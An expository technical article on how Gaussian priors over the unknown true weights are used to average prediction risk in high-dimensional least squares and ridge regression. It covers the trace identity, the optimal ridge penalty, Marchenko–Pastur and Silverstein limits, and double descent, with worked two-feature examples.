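# Gaussian priors on the true weights in high-dimensional least squares

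## Least squares and the unknown true weights

Least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear model to data, chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between the model's predictions and the observed responses. How well the fitted model predicts new responses depends on the unknown true weights that generated the data. In high-dimensional regression, where the number of weights is close to or exceeds the number of data points, theorists often assume that the true weights were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, called a prior, and average the prediction error over it. This average has simple formulas, many of them exact in the limit of large data sets. It is harder to determine what the average implies for a single data set, which has one fixed vector of true weights.

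### The model and its risk

Suppose there are n training samples. Sample i has a vector xᵢ of p features and a response yᵢ. In a genetic study the features might be a person's genotypes at p sites and the response their height. The model is

yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + εᵢ

where β holds the p true weights and the noise εᵢ has mean zero and variance σ². The features have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the features vary most. Stacking the samples gives an n × p matrix X and a vector y of n responses.

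An estimator is a rule that turns X and y into an estimate β̂ of the weights. The test is a fresh sample from the same source. On that sample the expected squared error of the prediction is σ², which no method can remove, plus the excess risk

(β̂ − β)ᵀ Σ (β̂ − β).

Σ appears in the middle because an error in the weights matters more along directions where the features vary more.

Averaging the excess risk over the training noise, with X held fixed, splits it into two parts. In the form that Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, use, they are

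bias = (E[β̂|X] − β)ᵀ Σ (E[β̂|X] − β)

variance = Tr(Σ Cov(β̂|X))

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The bias (already a squared quantity in this convention) is the error that would remain if one could average the estimate over many draws of the noise. The variance measures how much the estimate jumps about from draw to draw.

The sample covariance is Σ̂ = XᵀX/n. If the columns of X are linearly independent, which requires p ≤ n, ordinary least squares gives β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Its bias is zero and its variance is (σ²/n) Tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ), so its risk does not depend on the true weights.

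With more features than samples this no longer holds. Infinitely many weight vectors now fit the training data exactly, apart from degenerate cases, and one needs a rule for choosing among them. The minimum-norm interpolator takes the shortest, β̂ = (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀy, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. Gradient descent on the squared error also ends up there if it starts from zero and takes small enough steps, which is one reason machine-learning researchers study this estimator. Ridge regression gives up the exact fit. It minimises ‖y − Xb‖²/n + λ‖b‖² over b, and the solution is

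β̂ = (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy/n.

As the penalty λ shrinks to zero, ridge regression turns into the minimum-norm interpolator, hence the nickname "ridgeless". For ridge regression the two parts of the risk are

bias = λ² βᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ Σ (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹β

variance = (σ²/n) Tr[Σ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ Σ̂ (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹]

and for the interpolator the bias becomes βᵀΠΣΠβ, where Π projects onto the null space of X, the directions along which no training sample has any component. The variance never involves β. The bias always does, and that is where the whole difficulty sits.

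Most exact results on these quantities are for the proportional regime, in which n and p grow together and p/n tends to a constant γ. In the older limit, where p is fixed and n grows, the excess risk of ordinary least squares tends to zero, so that limit is of little use for problems where p is comparable to n. In the proportional regime, Σ̂ does not converge to Σ, but the distribution of its eigenvalues does converge, and the excess risk tends to a limit that is usually not zero. For ordinary least squares with γ below 1, this limit is σ²γ/(1 − γ). It equals the noise variance at γ = 1/2, is nine times as large at γ = 0.9, and diverges as γ approaches 1.

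Part of the interest in γ above 1 comes from neural networks, which often have more parameters than training examples and can fit those examples perfectly. Hastie and colleagues note that a very large network whose parameters barely change during training behaves approximately like a linear model with the network's gradients as features. They add that this approximation holds only in this "lazy" regime and doesn't capture how networks learn features.

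### Worst case, fixed truth, average

A small example shows three ways to treat the unknown true weights β. Suppose there is one noiseless training sample with two features, Σ = I, and the sample's features happen to be (1, 0). The response is then β₁, the minimum-norm interpolator is (β₁, 0), and the excess risk is β₂². The data contain no information about β₂. One can take the worst case over β, but β₂² has no upper limit. One can leave the risk as β₂², which is correct but can't be evaluated without knowing β₂. Or one can assume that β came from a distribution with no preferred direction and expected squared length r², which makes the average excess risk r²/2.

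Worst-case analysis makes the fewest assumptions about the true weights. When there are at least as many samples as features, Mourtada (2019) proves in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that ordinary least squares has the smallest possible worst-case risk, unless the feature distribution puts positive probability on a hyperplane. When p > n, the worst-case risk is unbounded for every estimator. Since X has fewer rows than columns, some unit vector v satisfies Xv = 0. If the true weights are either β = tv or β = −tv, the responses are pure noise in both cases, so no procedure can tell the two apart. For any estimate β̂, the mean of the two excess risks is β̂ᵀΣβ̂ + t²vᵀΣv, so at least one of them is at least t²vᵀΣv, and t can be arbitrarily large.

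This argument has a gap, because v depends on the features, but a worst-case β must be the same for every draw of them. Mourtada closes the gap with a prior under which the true weights are independent Gaussians with variance s². When p exceeds n, the best achievable risk, averaged over this prior, is at least s² times the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The worst-case risk cannot be below an average, so it is at least this large for every s, and letting s grow shows that it is infinite. The proof uses the prior only to get this bound, and the conclusion concerns fixed weights, without assuming that they are Gaussian.

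Confining β to a bounded set, such as a ball or an ellipsoid, can make the worst-case error finite. Ayme and Loureiro (2025) take this approach in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality for linear rules*. They contrast the infinite error of the unrestricted worst case with a body of results in which the typical error stays bounded when p is greater than n and the random features are well behaved. But the shape and size of the set are themselves assumptions about the true weights.

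Hastie and colleagues keep β fixed and compute the risk for that β. When Σ = I this works beautifully. Gaussian features with identity covariance look the same after any rotation, so the direction of β cannot matter, and the expected bias of the interpolator is ‖β‖²(1 − n/p). The training samples span only n of the p dimensions, and the part of β outside them is lost. In the proportional regime with γ above 1 the full excess risk tends to

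‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1),

and the only thing one has to know about the truth is its length. For a general Σ the symmetry is gone. Hastie and colleagues still obtain an accurate formula, but it takes as input the squared component of β along every eigenvector of Σ. That is p unknown numbers. The formula is excellent for asking "what if β looked like this?" and gives no single answer for the β at hand.

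Averaging over a prior replaces those p numbers with a few parameters. The usual choice is the isotropic prior, which has mean zero and covariance (r²/p)I, so that no direction in weight space is favoured and r² is the expected squared length of β. Its one free parameter, r², matters mostly through the signal-to-noise ratio r²/σ². The excess risk averaged over the prior is called the average-case risk, or Bayes risk, and its bias term reduces to a trace that does not contain β. An anisotropic prior has some other covariance Σ_β, which lets the weights be larger in some directions than in others. With either prior, the average risk can be far from the risk at any particular β. In the example, the average is r²/2, but true weights of squared length r² can have an excess risk anywhere from zero to r².

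### Belief and device

Statisticians had put Gaussian distributions on regression weights long before anyone used them to study interpolation, and for a different purpose. In 1972 Lindley and Smith, in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, treated the prior as a statement of what one knows before seeing the data. Their key notion is exchangeability: one's opinion about the weights does not change if someone permutes their labels. If the weights are exchangeable, Gaussian and centred on zero, Bayes's theorem combines the prior with the data, and the posterior mean is

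β̂ = (XᵀX + kI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where k is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of a single weight. This is ridge regression. In the notation used above, k = nλ, and a prior variance of r²/p per weight gives λ = γσ²/r². Hoerl and Kennard had argued for ridge regression in 1970 on non-Bayesian grounds and chose k by eye, raising it until the estimates stabilised. Lindley and Smith estimated k from the data. On a ten-factor example that Hoerl and Kennard had also analysed they got 0.039, against Hoerl and Kennard's 0.250, so the two readings of the same formula can lead to quite different amounts of shrinkage.

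A prior of this sort has to be realistic, as Lindley and Smith stress several times. In a field trial of crop varieties, for instance, exchangeability is the wrong assumption if some of the varieties are controls. The prior can also be tested by prediction. Lindley and Smith report that Novick and coworkers fitted grade averages to test scores at 22 American colleges using 1968 data, then predicted the 1969 grades. The Bayes estimates used a prior that tied the colleges' regressions together. With only a quarter of the data from each college, the mean squared error was 0.621 for least squares and 0.560 for the Bayes estimates. Least squares did as well as this only when fitted to the full data.

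Lindley and Smith also explicitly said that they were not fitting a random-effects model. In such a model the coefficients actually vary at random, as when the schools in a study are sampled from a larger population, and the analyst often wants to learn about that population. Lindley and Smith wanted to estimate the particular coefficients in their problem. The later literature blurs this distinction by using "random-effects assumption" to mean that the weights have mean zero and covariance (r²/p)I, whether or not they are Gaussian, even when the coefficients are not sampled from a population.

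A prior can also serve only as a device for averaging, as it does in Mourtada's proof, and we use priors this way in what follows. We do not update the prior, and it need not describe anyone's opinion, but averaging over it must tell us something about the risk at a fixed β. The algebra overlaps with Bayesian algebra, so the two uses are easy to confuse, but requiring an informative average is different from requiring the prior to be a realistic belief.

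Physicists arrived at much the same calculations by studying neural networks. In the early 1990s Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, studied a single linear neuron that learns to imitate a "teacher", a second neuron whose fixed weights correspond to β. They followed gradient learning along the eigenvectors of the input correlation matrix and averaged over training sets, which let them write the error in terms of the density of the matrix's eigenvalues. With noiseless examples and an initial error of 1, the error after unlimited training is 1 − n/p when n is below p, and zero when n is above p. Hastie and colleagues later found the same expression for the bias with isotropic features. *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, also by Krogh and Hertz, analysed the ridge penalty in a linear network, under the machine-learning name "weight decay".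 In the first paper's calculation, they fixed the length of the teacher's weight vector and averaged over the training inputs. They needed no prior on the teacher, because the inputs have no preferred direction and the average error therefore doesn't depend on the teacher's direction.

Statisticians returned to the subject after several genomics researchers began to doubt that only a few genes matter for a given trait. Dicker (2011), in *Dense Signals, Linear Estimators, and Out-of-Sample Prediction for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, therefore studied "dense" signals, without assuming that most weights are zero. Dicker kept β fixed and allowed a general Σ, but used a version of ridge regression that penalises βᵀΣβ instead of ‖β‖². This penalty restores the symmetry, and the risk depends on the true parameters only through βᵀΣβ/σ², but using it requires knowing Σ or having a good estimate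 of it.

In *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, Dobriban and Wager (2015) studied ordinary ridge regression with correlated features, where no symmetry makes the risk independent of the direction of β. To remove this dependence, they assumed that the weights are random, with mean zero and covariance (r²/p)I. They then derived the limiting risk for general Σ, and in simulations the formula was already accurate with 20 training samples. They call the approach an "average-case analysis over dense parameters" and concede that the assumption is very strong. They justified it partly with evidence that dense ridge-type methods work well in practice. Such methods did well at classifying documents by word counts, with far more words than documents, and in one comparison of prediction algorithms in bioinformatics, ridge regression beat both boosting and the lasso, a method that sets many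 weights to zero.

A decade later, Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, described the random-effects assumption as standard in the field but said its significance there seems "somewhat ambiguous". In their view, much of the literature needs only the weaker condition that β does not align strongly with the extreme eigenvectors of the sample covariance. Their own results fail when β is parallel to the leading eigenvector.

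## How averaging turns risk into a trace

The bias of each estimator above is a quadratic form βᵀMβ, where β is the vector of true weights and M is a matrix built from the features. For ridge regression, M = λ²(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, and for the minimum-norm interpolator, M = ΠΣΠ. Averaging this form over a prior takes a few lines of algebra, and the result is exact for any number of samples and features.

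### The trace identity

In coordinates, βᵀMβ is the sum of Mᵢⱼβᵢβⱼ over all pairs i, j. With the training features held fixed, the entries of M are constants, so only the products βᵢβⱼ need averaging. For a prior with mean zero, the average of βᵢβⱼ is the (i, j) entry of Σ_β. Multiplying two symmetric matrices entry by entry and adding everything up gives the trace of their product, so

E[βᵀMβ] = tr(MΣ_β).

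An isotropic prior has Σ_β = (r²/p)I, and the identity becomes

E[βᵀMβ] = (r²/p) tr(M).

A prior with a nonzero mean μ adds the term μᵀMμ.

The trace of M is the sum of its eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue is the bias for a unit weight vector along the matching eigenvector. The isotropic average is therefore r² times the mean bias over these p perpendicular directions. Apart from r², the average depends only on the training features and Σ. Σ is usually unknown too, but one can learn about it from features alone.

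### A two-feature example

Let Σ = diag(4, 1), so that the first feature has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. There is one training observation, at x = (2, 1), with no noise. The minimum-norm fit recovers the part of β along x and sets the rest to zero. What it misses is the part along u = (1, −2)/√5, the unit vector perpendicular to x, so Π = uuᵀ. The feature variance along u is uᵀΣu = (4 + 4)/5 = 1.6, which gives

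M = ΠΣΠ = 1.6 uuᵀ.

The excess risk at a fixed β is then 1.6(uᵀβ)², or

0.32β₁² − 1.28β₁β₂ + 1.28β₂².

For β = (1, 0), the response is 2 and the fit is (0.8, 0.4). The error in the weights is therefore (−0.2, 0.4), and the excess risk is 4 × 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.32. For β = (0, 1), the excess risk is 1.28. It is zero when β lies along x, and its largest value for a unit vector is 1.6, when β lies along u.

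Suppose β has an isotropic prior with E‖β‖² = 1, so Σ_β = diag(0.5, 0.5). The average excess risk is tr(M)/2 = 0.8. An anisotropic prior with the same expected squared length, Σ_β = diag(0.8, 0.2), typically gives the larger weight to the first feature, which also has the larger variance. The average falls to 1.6 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4)/5 = 0.512. Swapping the two prior variances raises it to 1.088.

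The drop to 0.512 understates the improvement, because the second prior also puts more signal into the responses. Predicting zero everywhere has error βᵀΣβ, which averages 2.5 under the isotropic prior and 3.4 under the aligned prior, diag(0.8, 0.2). A single observation thus removes 68% of the average error under the isotropic prior and 85% under the aligned one.

### Averaging the ridge risk

With noise present, the error of ridge regression has two sources, and the derivation starts by separating them. Mourtada and Rosasco (2022), in *An elementary analysis of ridge regression with random design*, do this by substituting y = Xβ + ε into the ridge formula. Writing G for (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, one gets

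β̂ = GΣ̂β + GXᵀε/n.

Since Σ̂ = (Σ̂ + λI) − λI, the first term equals β − λGβ, and so

β̂ − β = −λGβ + GXᵀε/n.

The first part of the error is the shrinkage from the penalty, and the second is the training noise that enters the estimate. The excess risk is a quadratic form in this error with matrix Σ, so it expands into a term in β alone, a term in ε alone and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero whatever β and X are.

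The term involving only ε is a quadratic form in the noise, so the trace identity applies to it too, with covariance σ²I in place of Σ_β. Its average is (σ²/n) tr(ΣGΣ̂G), the earlier variance formula. The term involving only β is λ²βᵀGΣGβ, and its average under an isotropic prior is λ²(r²/p) tr(ΣG²).

Let λ* = γσ²/r², with γ = p/n. Then r²/p equals σ²/(nλ*), so both parts carry the factor σ²/n. The matrices G and Σ̂ commute, and the averaged excess risk is

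(σ²/n) tr[ΣG²(Σ̂ + (λ²/λ*)I)].

At λ = λ* the last bracket is Σ̂ + λ*I, the inverse of G. It cancels one of the two factors of G, and what remains is

(σ²/n) tr[Σ(Σ̂ + λ*I)⁻¹].

Dobriban and Wager derive their limiting risk from this formula with σ² = 1. (One intermediate line of their printed proof omits a factor n/p, but the result is correct.) The merged form has a single inverse, so its large-sample limit is much easier to find than that of the two separate traces.

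In the two-feature example, let the noise variance be 1 and keep the isotropic prior with r² = 1. There are two features and one sample, so γ = 2 and λ* = 2. The averaged risk at several penalties is:

| Penalty λ | Averaged bias | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum norm) | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 1.32 |
| 2 (= λ*) | 0.94 | 0.35 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 0.21 | 1.35 |

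The lowest total in the table is at λ*, and this is no accident of the numbers. Let vᵢ be the eigenvectors of the sample covariance Σ̂, let sᵢ be its eigenvalues, and let wᵢ = vᵢᵀΣvᵢ be the true feature variance along vᵢ. Direction i contributes (σ²/n)wᵢ times

(sᵢ + λ²/λ*)/(sᵢ + λ)² = 1/(sᵢ + λ*) + sᵢ(λ − λ*)² / [λ*(sᵢ + λ)²(sᵢ + λ*)].

Only the last term depends on λ. It is never negative and it vanishes at λ*, so λ* is the best ridge penalty on average for every feature matrix X and every Σ. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, remarked that for prediction error this optimality is "not at all clear analytically" and proved it indirectly, using Gaussian Bayes estimators. The decomposition above, which Stark and Steinberger give in an equivalent form, proves it directly. It also shows that the size of the penalty makes no difference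 in directions the training data contain nothing about. If sᵢ = 0, direction i contributes (r²/p)wᵢ at every positive λ. In the example, the direction u contributes 0.8 in every row of the table.

Letting λ go to zero gives the averaged risk of the minimum-norm interpolator, whose two parts Hastie and colleagues state for a fixed β:

(r²/p) tr(ΠΣ) + (σ²/n) tr(Σ̂⁺Σ).

If Σ = I and the n rows of X are linearly independent, tr(Π) is p − n and the bias is r²(1 − n/p). Averaging over β gives this expression for each such X, whereas with a fixed β and isotropic Gaussian features, one has to average over X to get it.

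Zhu and Lu (2026) use that difference in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, where they study how often, across training sets, the interpolator's risk is far above its typical value. At a fixed β, the bias would also vary with the training set. Averaging over the prior makes it constant, so all the variation in the risk comes from the noise part, which becomes very large when XXᵀ/n has an eigenvalue close to zero. They note that replacing the bias with its average changes only a bounded term and does not affect this mechanism.

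### Cross terms

The sum over single directions in the ridge formula exists only because of the averaging. Let bᵢ = vᵢᵀβ be the component of β along the i-th sample eigenvector. At a fixed β the bias is a sum over all pairs i, j of

λ² bᵢbⱼ vᵢᵀΣvⱼ / [(sᵢ + λ)(sⱼ + λ)].

The eigenvectors of Σ̂ differ from those of Σ, so vᵢᵀΣvⱼ is generally nonzero for i ≠ j. These cross terms can be large and can have either sign. In the two-feature example, where the coordinate axes play the role of the vᵢ, the cross term is −1.28β₁β₂. It lowers the excess risk of β = (1, 1)/√2 from 0.8 to 0.16 and raises that of β = (1, −1)/√2 from 0.8 to 1.44.

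Under an isotropic prior, the components of β are uncorrelated in every orthonormal basis, including one that depends on the sample. Each bᵢbⱼ with i ≠ j averages to zero and each bᵢ² averages to r²/p, which leaves only p of the p² terms. Under an anisotropic prior, bᵢbⱼ averages to vᵢᵀΣ_βvⱼ, which is usually not zero when i ≠ j. The formula tr(MΣ_β) still holds, but it no longer splits into one simple contribution per sample eigenvalue.

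The cross terms explain why Ali and colleagues prove a stronger result for estimation error than for prediction error when they compare ridge regression with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. When they measure error by the squared distance ‖β̂ − β‖², the identity replaces Σ, the cross terms are zero for every β, and their bound holds for each fixed β. For prediction error, they prove the bound only on average over an isotropic prior. Their proof does not work for an arbitrary fixed β, and they leave open whether the bound holds there.

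### Only the mean and covariance matter

Nothing so far has used the Gaussian shape of the prior. The same is true for any linear estimator, β̂ = Ay, where the matrix A may depend on X but not on y. The error is (AX − I)β + Aε, and averaging over β and ε gives

tr[(AX − I)ᵀΣ(AX − I)Σ_β] + σ² tr(AᵀΣA).

A mean-zero prior affects the average risk only through its covariance Σ_β. The formula covers ordinary least squares, the minimum-norm interpolator, ridge regression with a preset penalty, and gradient descent started from zero with a preset step size and number of steps. Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2021), in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*, use a family of priors whose covariance depends on Σ, and observe that one can take these priors to be Gaussian when the estimator is linear. Ali and colleagues point out that the noise need not be Gaussian either,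 since only its mean and variance affect the result.

In the two-feature example, the excess risk averages 0.8 under three different priors with covariance diag(0.5, 0.5). The first is Gaussian. The second sets each weight to +1/√2 or −1/√2 by a coin flip, and the excess risk is 0.16 when the signs agree and 1.44 when they differ. The third is sparse. It picks one of the two weights at random, sets it to +1 or −1, and leaves the other at zero, which gives an excess risk of 0.32 or 1.28. The average risk of ridge regression is the same for a sparse prior as for the dense parameters Dobriban and Wager describe, provided the covariance is the same. The weights must be uncorrelated but can be dependent, as are the coordinates of a vector drawn uniformly from a sphere. If the two weights each had variance 0.5 and their correlation were ρ, the average would be 0.8 − 0.64ρ.

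If M is a multiple of the identity, tr(MΣ_β) depends on the prior only through E‖β‖², so isotropic and anisotropic priors with the same E‖β‖² give the same answer. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) gives an example. With isotropic features, its approximation to the ridge risk depends on the weights only through their length, and the penalty that minimises the average of this approximation depends on the prior only through E‖β‖².

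Numerical analysts use the same freedom in the opposite direction, to estimate a trace by averaging. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026) describes how to do this for a matrix A that is too large to write down but can be multiplied by vectors. One draws random vectors ω with identity covariance and averages ωᵀAω. Gaussian entries, random signs and suitably scaled points on a sphere all give tr(A) on average, so one chooses among them for precision.

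For linear estimators, assuming a Gaussian prior is a convenience. The assumption matters when nonlinear estimators are also considered. If the prior is isotropic Gaussian and the noise is Gaussian, ridge regression at λ* has the lowest average risk of any estimator, linear or nonlinear.

### Where the identity stops

The lasso is not linear in y, and its average error depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Suppose the data reveal every weight without noise and Σ = I. With orthonormal features, the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount t, and sets it to zero if its magnitude is below t. Its squared error on a weight βⱼ is therefore the smaller of βⱼ² and t². Let t = 1, and consider two priors under which every weight has mean zero and variance 1. If each weight is +1 or −1, the lasso sets them all to zero and the average squared error per weight is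 1. If one weight in a hundred is +10 or −10 and the rest are zero, the average is 0.01. A ridge penalty that halves every coefficient has an average error of 0.25 under both priors.

Even ridge regression is no longer linear in the responses when the penalty depends on them, as it does in cross-validation and in the method of Stark and Steinberger, who estimate σ² and r² from ‖y‖² and ‖Xᵀy‖² and plug them into λ*. The trace formula then holds only approximately. Stark and Steinberger prove that the added risk from estimating the penalty vanishes in the proportional regime, so the approximation is good for large data sets.

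Squared error is essential too. Dobriban and Wager also analyse regularised discriminant analysis, which sorts samples into two classes and has an error rate that is a nonlinear function of several quadratic forms. Because the average of a nonlinear function is not the function of the average, they assume more than a mean and a covariance for classification. The coordinates of the difference between the class means must also be independent and have slightly more than four bounded moments.

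The identity also requires β to be independent of the training features. Stark and Steinberger include this in their version of the random-effects assumption, which makes β, X and the noise jointly independent. The prior may depend on Σ, which is a fixed property of the population, but not on the particular sample. Without independence, the trace formula can give the wrong risk. In the two-feature example, let the observation be (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) or (−2, 1) with equal probability, so that the features have mean zero and covariance diag(4, 1). Suppose the true weight vector has length 1 and points along the observed x or directly away from it, with equal probability. Over many repetitions its covariance is diag(0.8, 0.2), for which the trace formula gives 0.512. The actual excess risk is zero every time, because the fit always recovers a vector along x. If β were always perpendicular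 to x, the covariance would be diag(0.2, 0.8) and the formula would give 1.088, but the actual excess risk would be 1.6. A similar dependence can arise in practice when an analyst uses the training responses to decide which features to keep, because the retained columns of X then carry information about β.

Even where the identity holds exactly, it gives only the mean of the risk, and the spread around that mean depends on the prior's shape. In the two-feature example, the excess risk has mean 0.8 under both priors, but its variance is 1.28 under the Gaussian prior and 0.41 under the coin-flip prior. These variances follow from the formulas in *Hutch++* (2020) for Gaussian vectors and in *Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation* (2023) for random signs.

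## Exact risk formulas under an isotropic prior

After averaging over an isotropic prior, the risk formula still contains traces that depend on the sample covariance Σ̂, which varies between training sets. In the proportional regime, these traces converge to fixed numbers that depend only on γ, the penalty and the eigenvalues of Σ. Random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, gives these limits.

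### From eigenvalues to traces

Suppose that Σ = I, so every eigenvalue of Σ is 1. With far more samples than features, the eigenvalues of Σ̂ are all close to 1. When p is comparable to n they spread out, and Marchenko and Pastur proved in 1967 that their histogram approaches a fixed curve that runs from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)². Even with four samples per feature (γ = 1/4), the sample eigenvalues range from about 0.25 to 2.25. When γ exceeds 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of them are exactly zero, because n samples can't span p dimensions.

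For a general Σ, a limiting distribution F of the sample eigenvalues still exists if the eigenvalues of Σ themselves approach some distribution H. It usually has no explicit formula, so theorists work with its Stieltjes transform,

m(z) = ∫ dF(s)/(s − z).

Ridge regression uses m(z) only at z = −λ. The value m(−λ) is the limit of (1/p) tr[(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹], which is the average of 1/(s + λ) over the sample eigenvalues s. The derivative m′(−λ) is the limiting average of 1/(s + λ)².

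The companion transform v(−λ) is the average of 1/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues of the n × n matrix XXᵀ/n. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Σ̂ and differs only in its number of zeros, which gives

λv(−λ) = 1 − γ + γλm(−λ).

The companion is useful because it solves a short equation, named after Silverstein:

1/v = λ + γ ∫ t/(1 + tv) dH(t).

The integral is an average over the eigenvalues t of Σ. The equation has v on both sides, so it is a fixed-point equation, and it has exactly one positive solution v for each positive λ. One can draw the whole curve without solving the equation by choosing values of v and computing the corresponding λ. Dobriban and Wager compute their risk curves this way.

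The average risk of ridge regression at λ* contains the trace of Σ(Σ̂ + λ*I)⁻¹, which mixes the true covariance with the sample one. Sample eigenvalues alone don't determine such a trace, because it also depends on the angles between the eigenvectors of the two matrices. For large matrices, however, one may replace λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ inside the trace by (I + vΣ)⁻¹, which is not random. The trace divided by p then tends to (1/λ) ∫ t/(1 + tv) dH(t). By the fixed-point equation, the integral equals (1/v − λ)/γ, so

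(1/p) tr[Σ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹] → (1/γ) [1/(λv(−λ)) − 1].

The formula now depends on Σ only through the number v. Ledoit and Péché proved a limit of this kind in 2011, and Dobriban and Wager built on it. Stark and Steinberger later re-proved it using the replacement idea, under weaker assumptions on the distribution of the features.

### The limiting risk for any covariance

Multiplying this limit by σ²γ gives the limiting excess risk of ridge regression at λ* = γσ²/r²:

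σ² [1/(λ*v(−λ*)) − 1].

Dobriban and Wager set σ² = 1 and include the noise of the new observation in the risk, which leaves

R* = 1/(λ*v(−λ*)).

The theorem assumes that the features have the form X = ZΣ^(1/2), where the entries of Z are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero, variance 1 and a bounded twelfth moment. The eigenvalues of Σ must stay below some constant, and their distribution must approach a limit H. The prior on the weights is isotropic, and the noise is independent of everything else. The features, weights and noise need not be Gaussian. The convergence is almost sure, so it holds along a typical sequence of training sets, not only on average.

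At other penalties the average risk also contains the trace of Σ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻². That is minus the derivative of the previous trace with respect to λ, so its limit follows by differentiation. With σ² = 1 the result is

R(λ) = [1/(λv)] · {1 + (λ/λ* − 1)(1 − λv′/v)},

where v and v′ are taken at −λ. At λ = λ* the second term in the braces vanishes and R* returns.

One can evaluate R* without knowing Σ. By the relation between m and v, λ*v equals 1 − γ + γλ*m, and (1/p) tr[(Σ̂ + λ*I)⁻¹] estimates m from the training features. The feature matrix and the signal-to-noise ratio are therefore enough to predict the average performance of tuned ridge regression.

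Dobriban and Wager checked the formula on two covariance structures with r² = 1. The first has eigenvalues spaced like the quantiles of an exponential distribution, and they trained on 20 samples. The second, from population genetics, describes populations related by a balanced binary tree, and they used 16 features and 16/γ samples. In both cases the theoretical curve was close to the average error over 50,000 test cases. The two structures also gave very similar curves, which surprised them because the exponential one had been far harder in their classification experiments.

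The isotropic prior also makes it easier to extend results from ridge regression to other methods, such as gradient descent, that rescale each sample eigenvector by a continuous function of its eigenvalue. The average risk of such a method is a weighted sum over sample eigenvalues, where the i-th weight is proportional to vᵢᵀΣvᵢ and vᵢ is the i-th eigenvector. These weights are nonnegative and have a bounded sum, so convergence of the Stieltjes transform implies convergence of the average risk for every continuous rescaling.

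With a fixed β, the cross terms between eigenvectors reappear and some weights are negative, so the limit of the Stieltjes transforms may not determine the limits of other weighted sums. Stark, Köstenberger and Dörnemann (2026), in *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures*, give a simple example with a weight of √n at the point 1/n and a weight of −√n at 0. The Stieltjes transform tends to zero, yet the weighted sum of √x is 1 for every n. They also construct a Gaussian regression model, with two distinct eigenvalues of Σ and a fixed β, in which the weights have no limit although their transforms converge. The prediction risk still converges, but they have to prove it another way.

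### Identity covariance

When Σ = I the fixed-point equation reduces to 1/v = λ + γ/(1 + v), a quadratic. Solving it gives, again with σ² = 1,

R* = ½ [1 + a + √((1 − a)² + 4r²)], where a = (1 − 1/γ)r².

With two features per sample (γ = 2), noise variance 1 and r² = 4, λ* = 0.5 and the quadratic is v² + 3v − 2 = 0, whose positive root is v = 0.5616. The risk is 1/(0.5 × 0.5616) = 3.56, of which 1 is noise, so the excess risk is 2.56. The minimum-norm interpolator has an excess risk of 3, and always predicting zero has an excess risk of 4.

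Hastie and colleagues derive separate formulas for the bias, r²λ²m′(−λ), and the variance, σ²γ[m(−λ) − λm′(−λ)]. Tuned ridge regression improves on the interpolator by cutting the variance from 1 to 0.35, while the bias rises only slightly, from 2 to 2.21. With twice as many features as samples, no choice of penalty recovers much of the signal, and most of the remaining error is bias.

These numbers apply when λ* is known. Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training sample from all the others, gives the same limit.

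### The peak at γ = 1

As before, the limiting excess risk without a penalty for isotropic features is σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1 and r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1. The table compares this risk with that of tuned ridge regression for σ² = 1 and r² = 4. Predicting zero has an excess risk of 4 for every γ.

| γ = p/n | No penalty | Tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 4.00 | 1.24 |
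| 0.9 | 9.00 | 1.40 |
| 1 | diverges | 1.56 |
| 1.1 | 10.36 | 1.71 |
| 1.5 | 3.33 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 3.71 | 3.69 |

As γ increases, the unpenalised risk rises to a peak at γ = 1, where the model can just fit the training data exactly, and then falls. Machine-learning researchers call this double descent, after the second fall in error that they observed in large neural networks. Adding samples lowers γ, so more data can increase the risk. With 1,000 features, going from 500 samples to 900 raises the excess risk from 3 to 9.4.

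Near the peak, the fit does worse than predicting zero. In terms of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), Hastie and colleagues find that it beats predicting zero only if γ is below SNR/(SNR + 1) or above SNR/(SNR − 1). For the worked example's SNR of 4, these thresholds are 0.8 and 4/3. If the SNR is 1 or less, the interpolator never beats zero at any γ above 1. If the SNR is greater than 1, the risk beyond the peak has a local minimum at γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1). For an SNR of 4 the minimum is at γ = 2, which happens to be the value used in the worked example.

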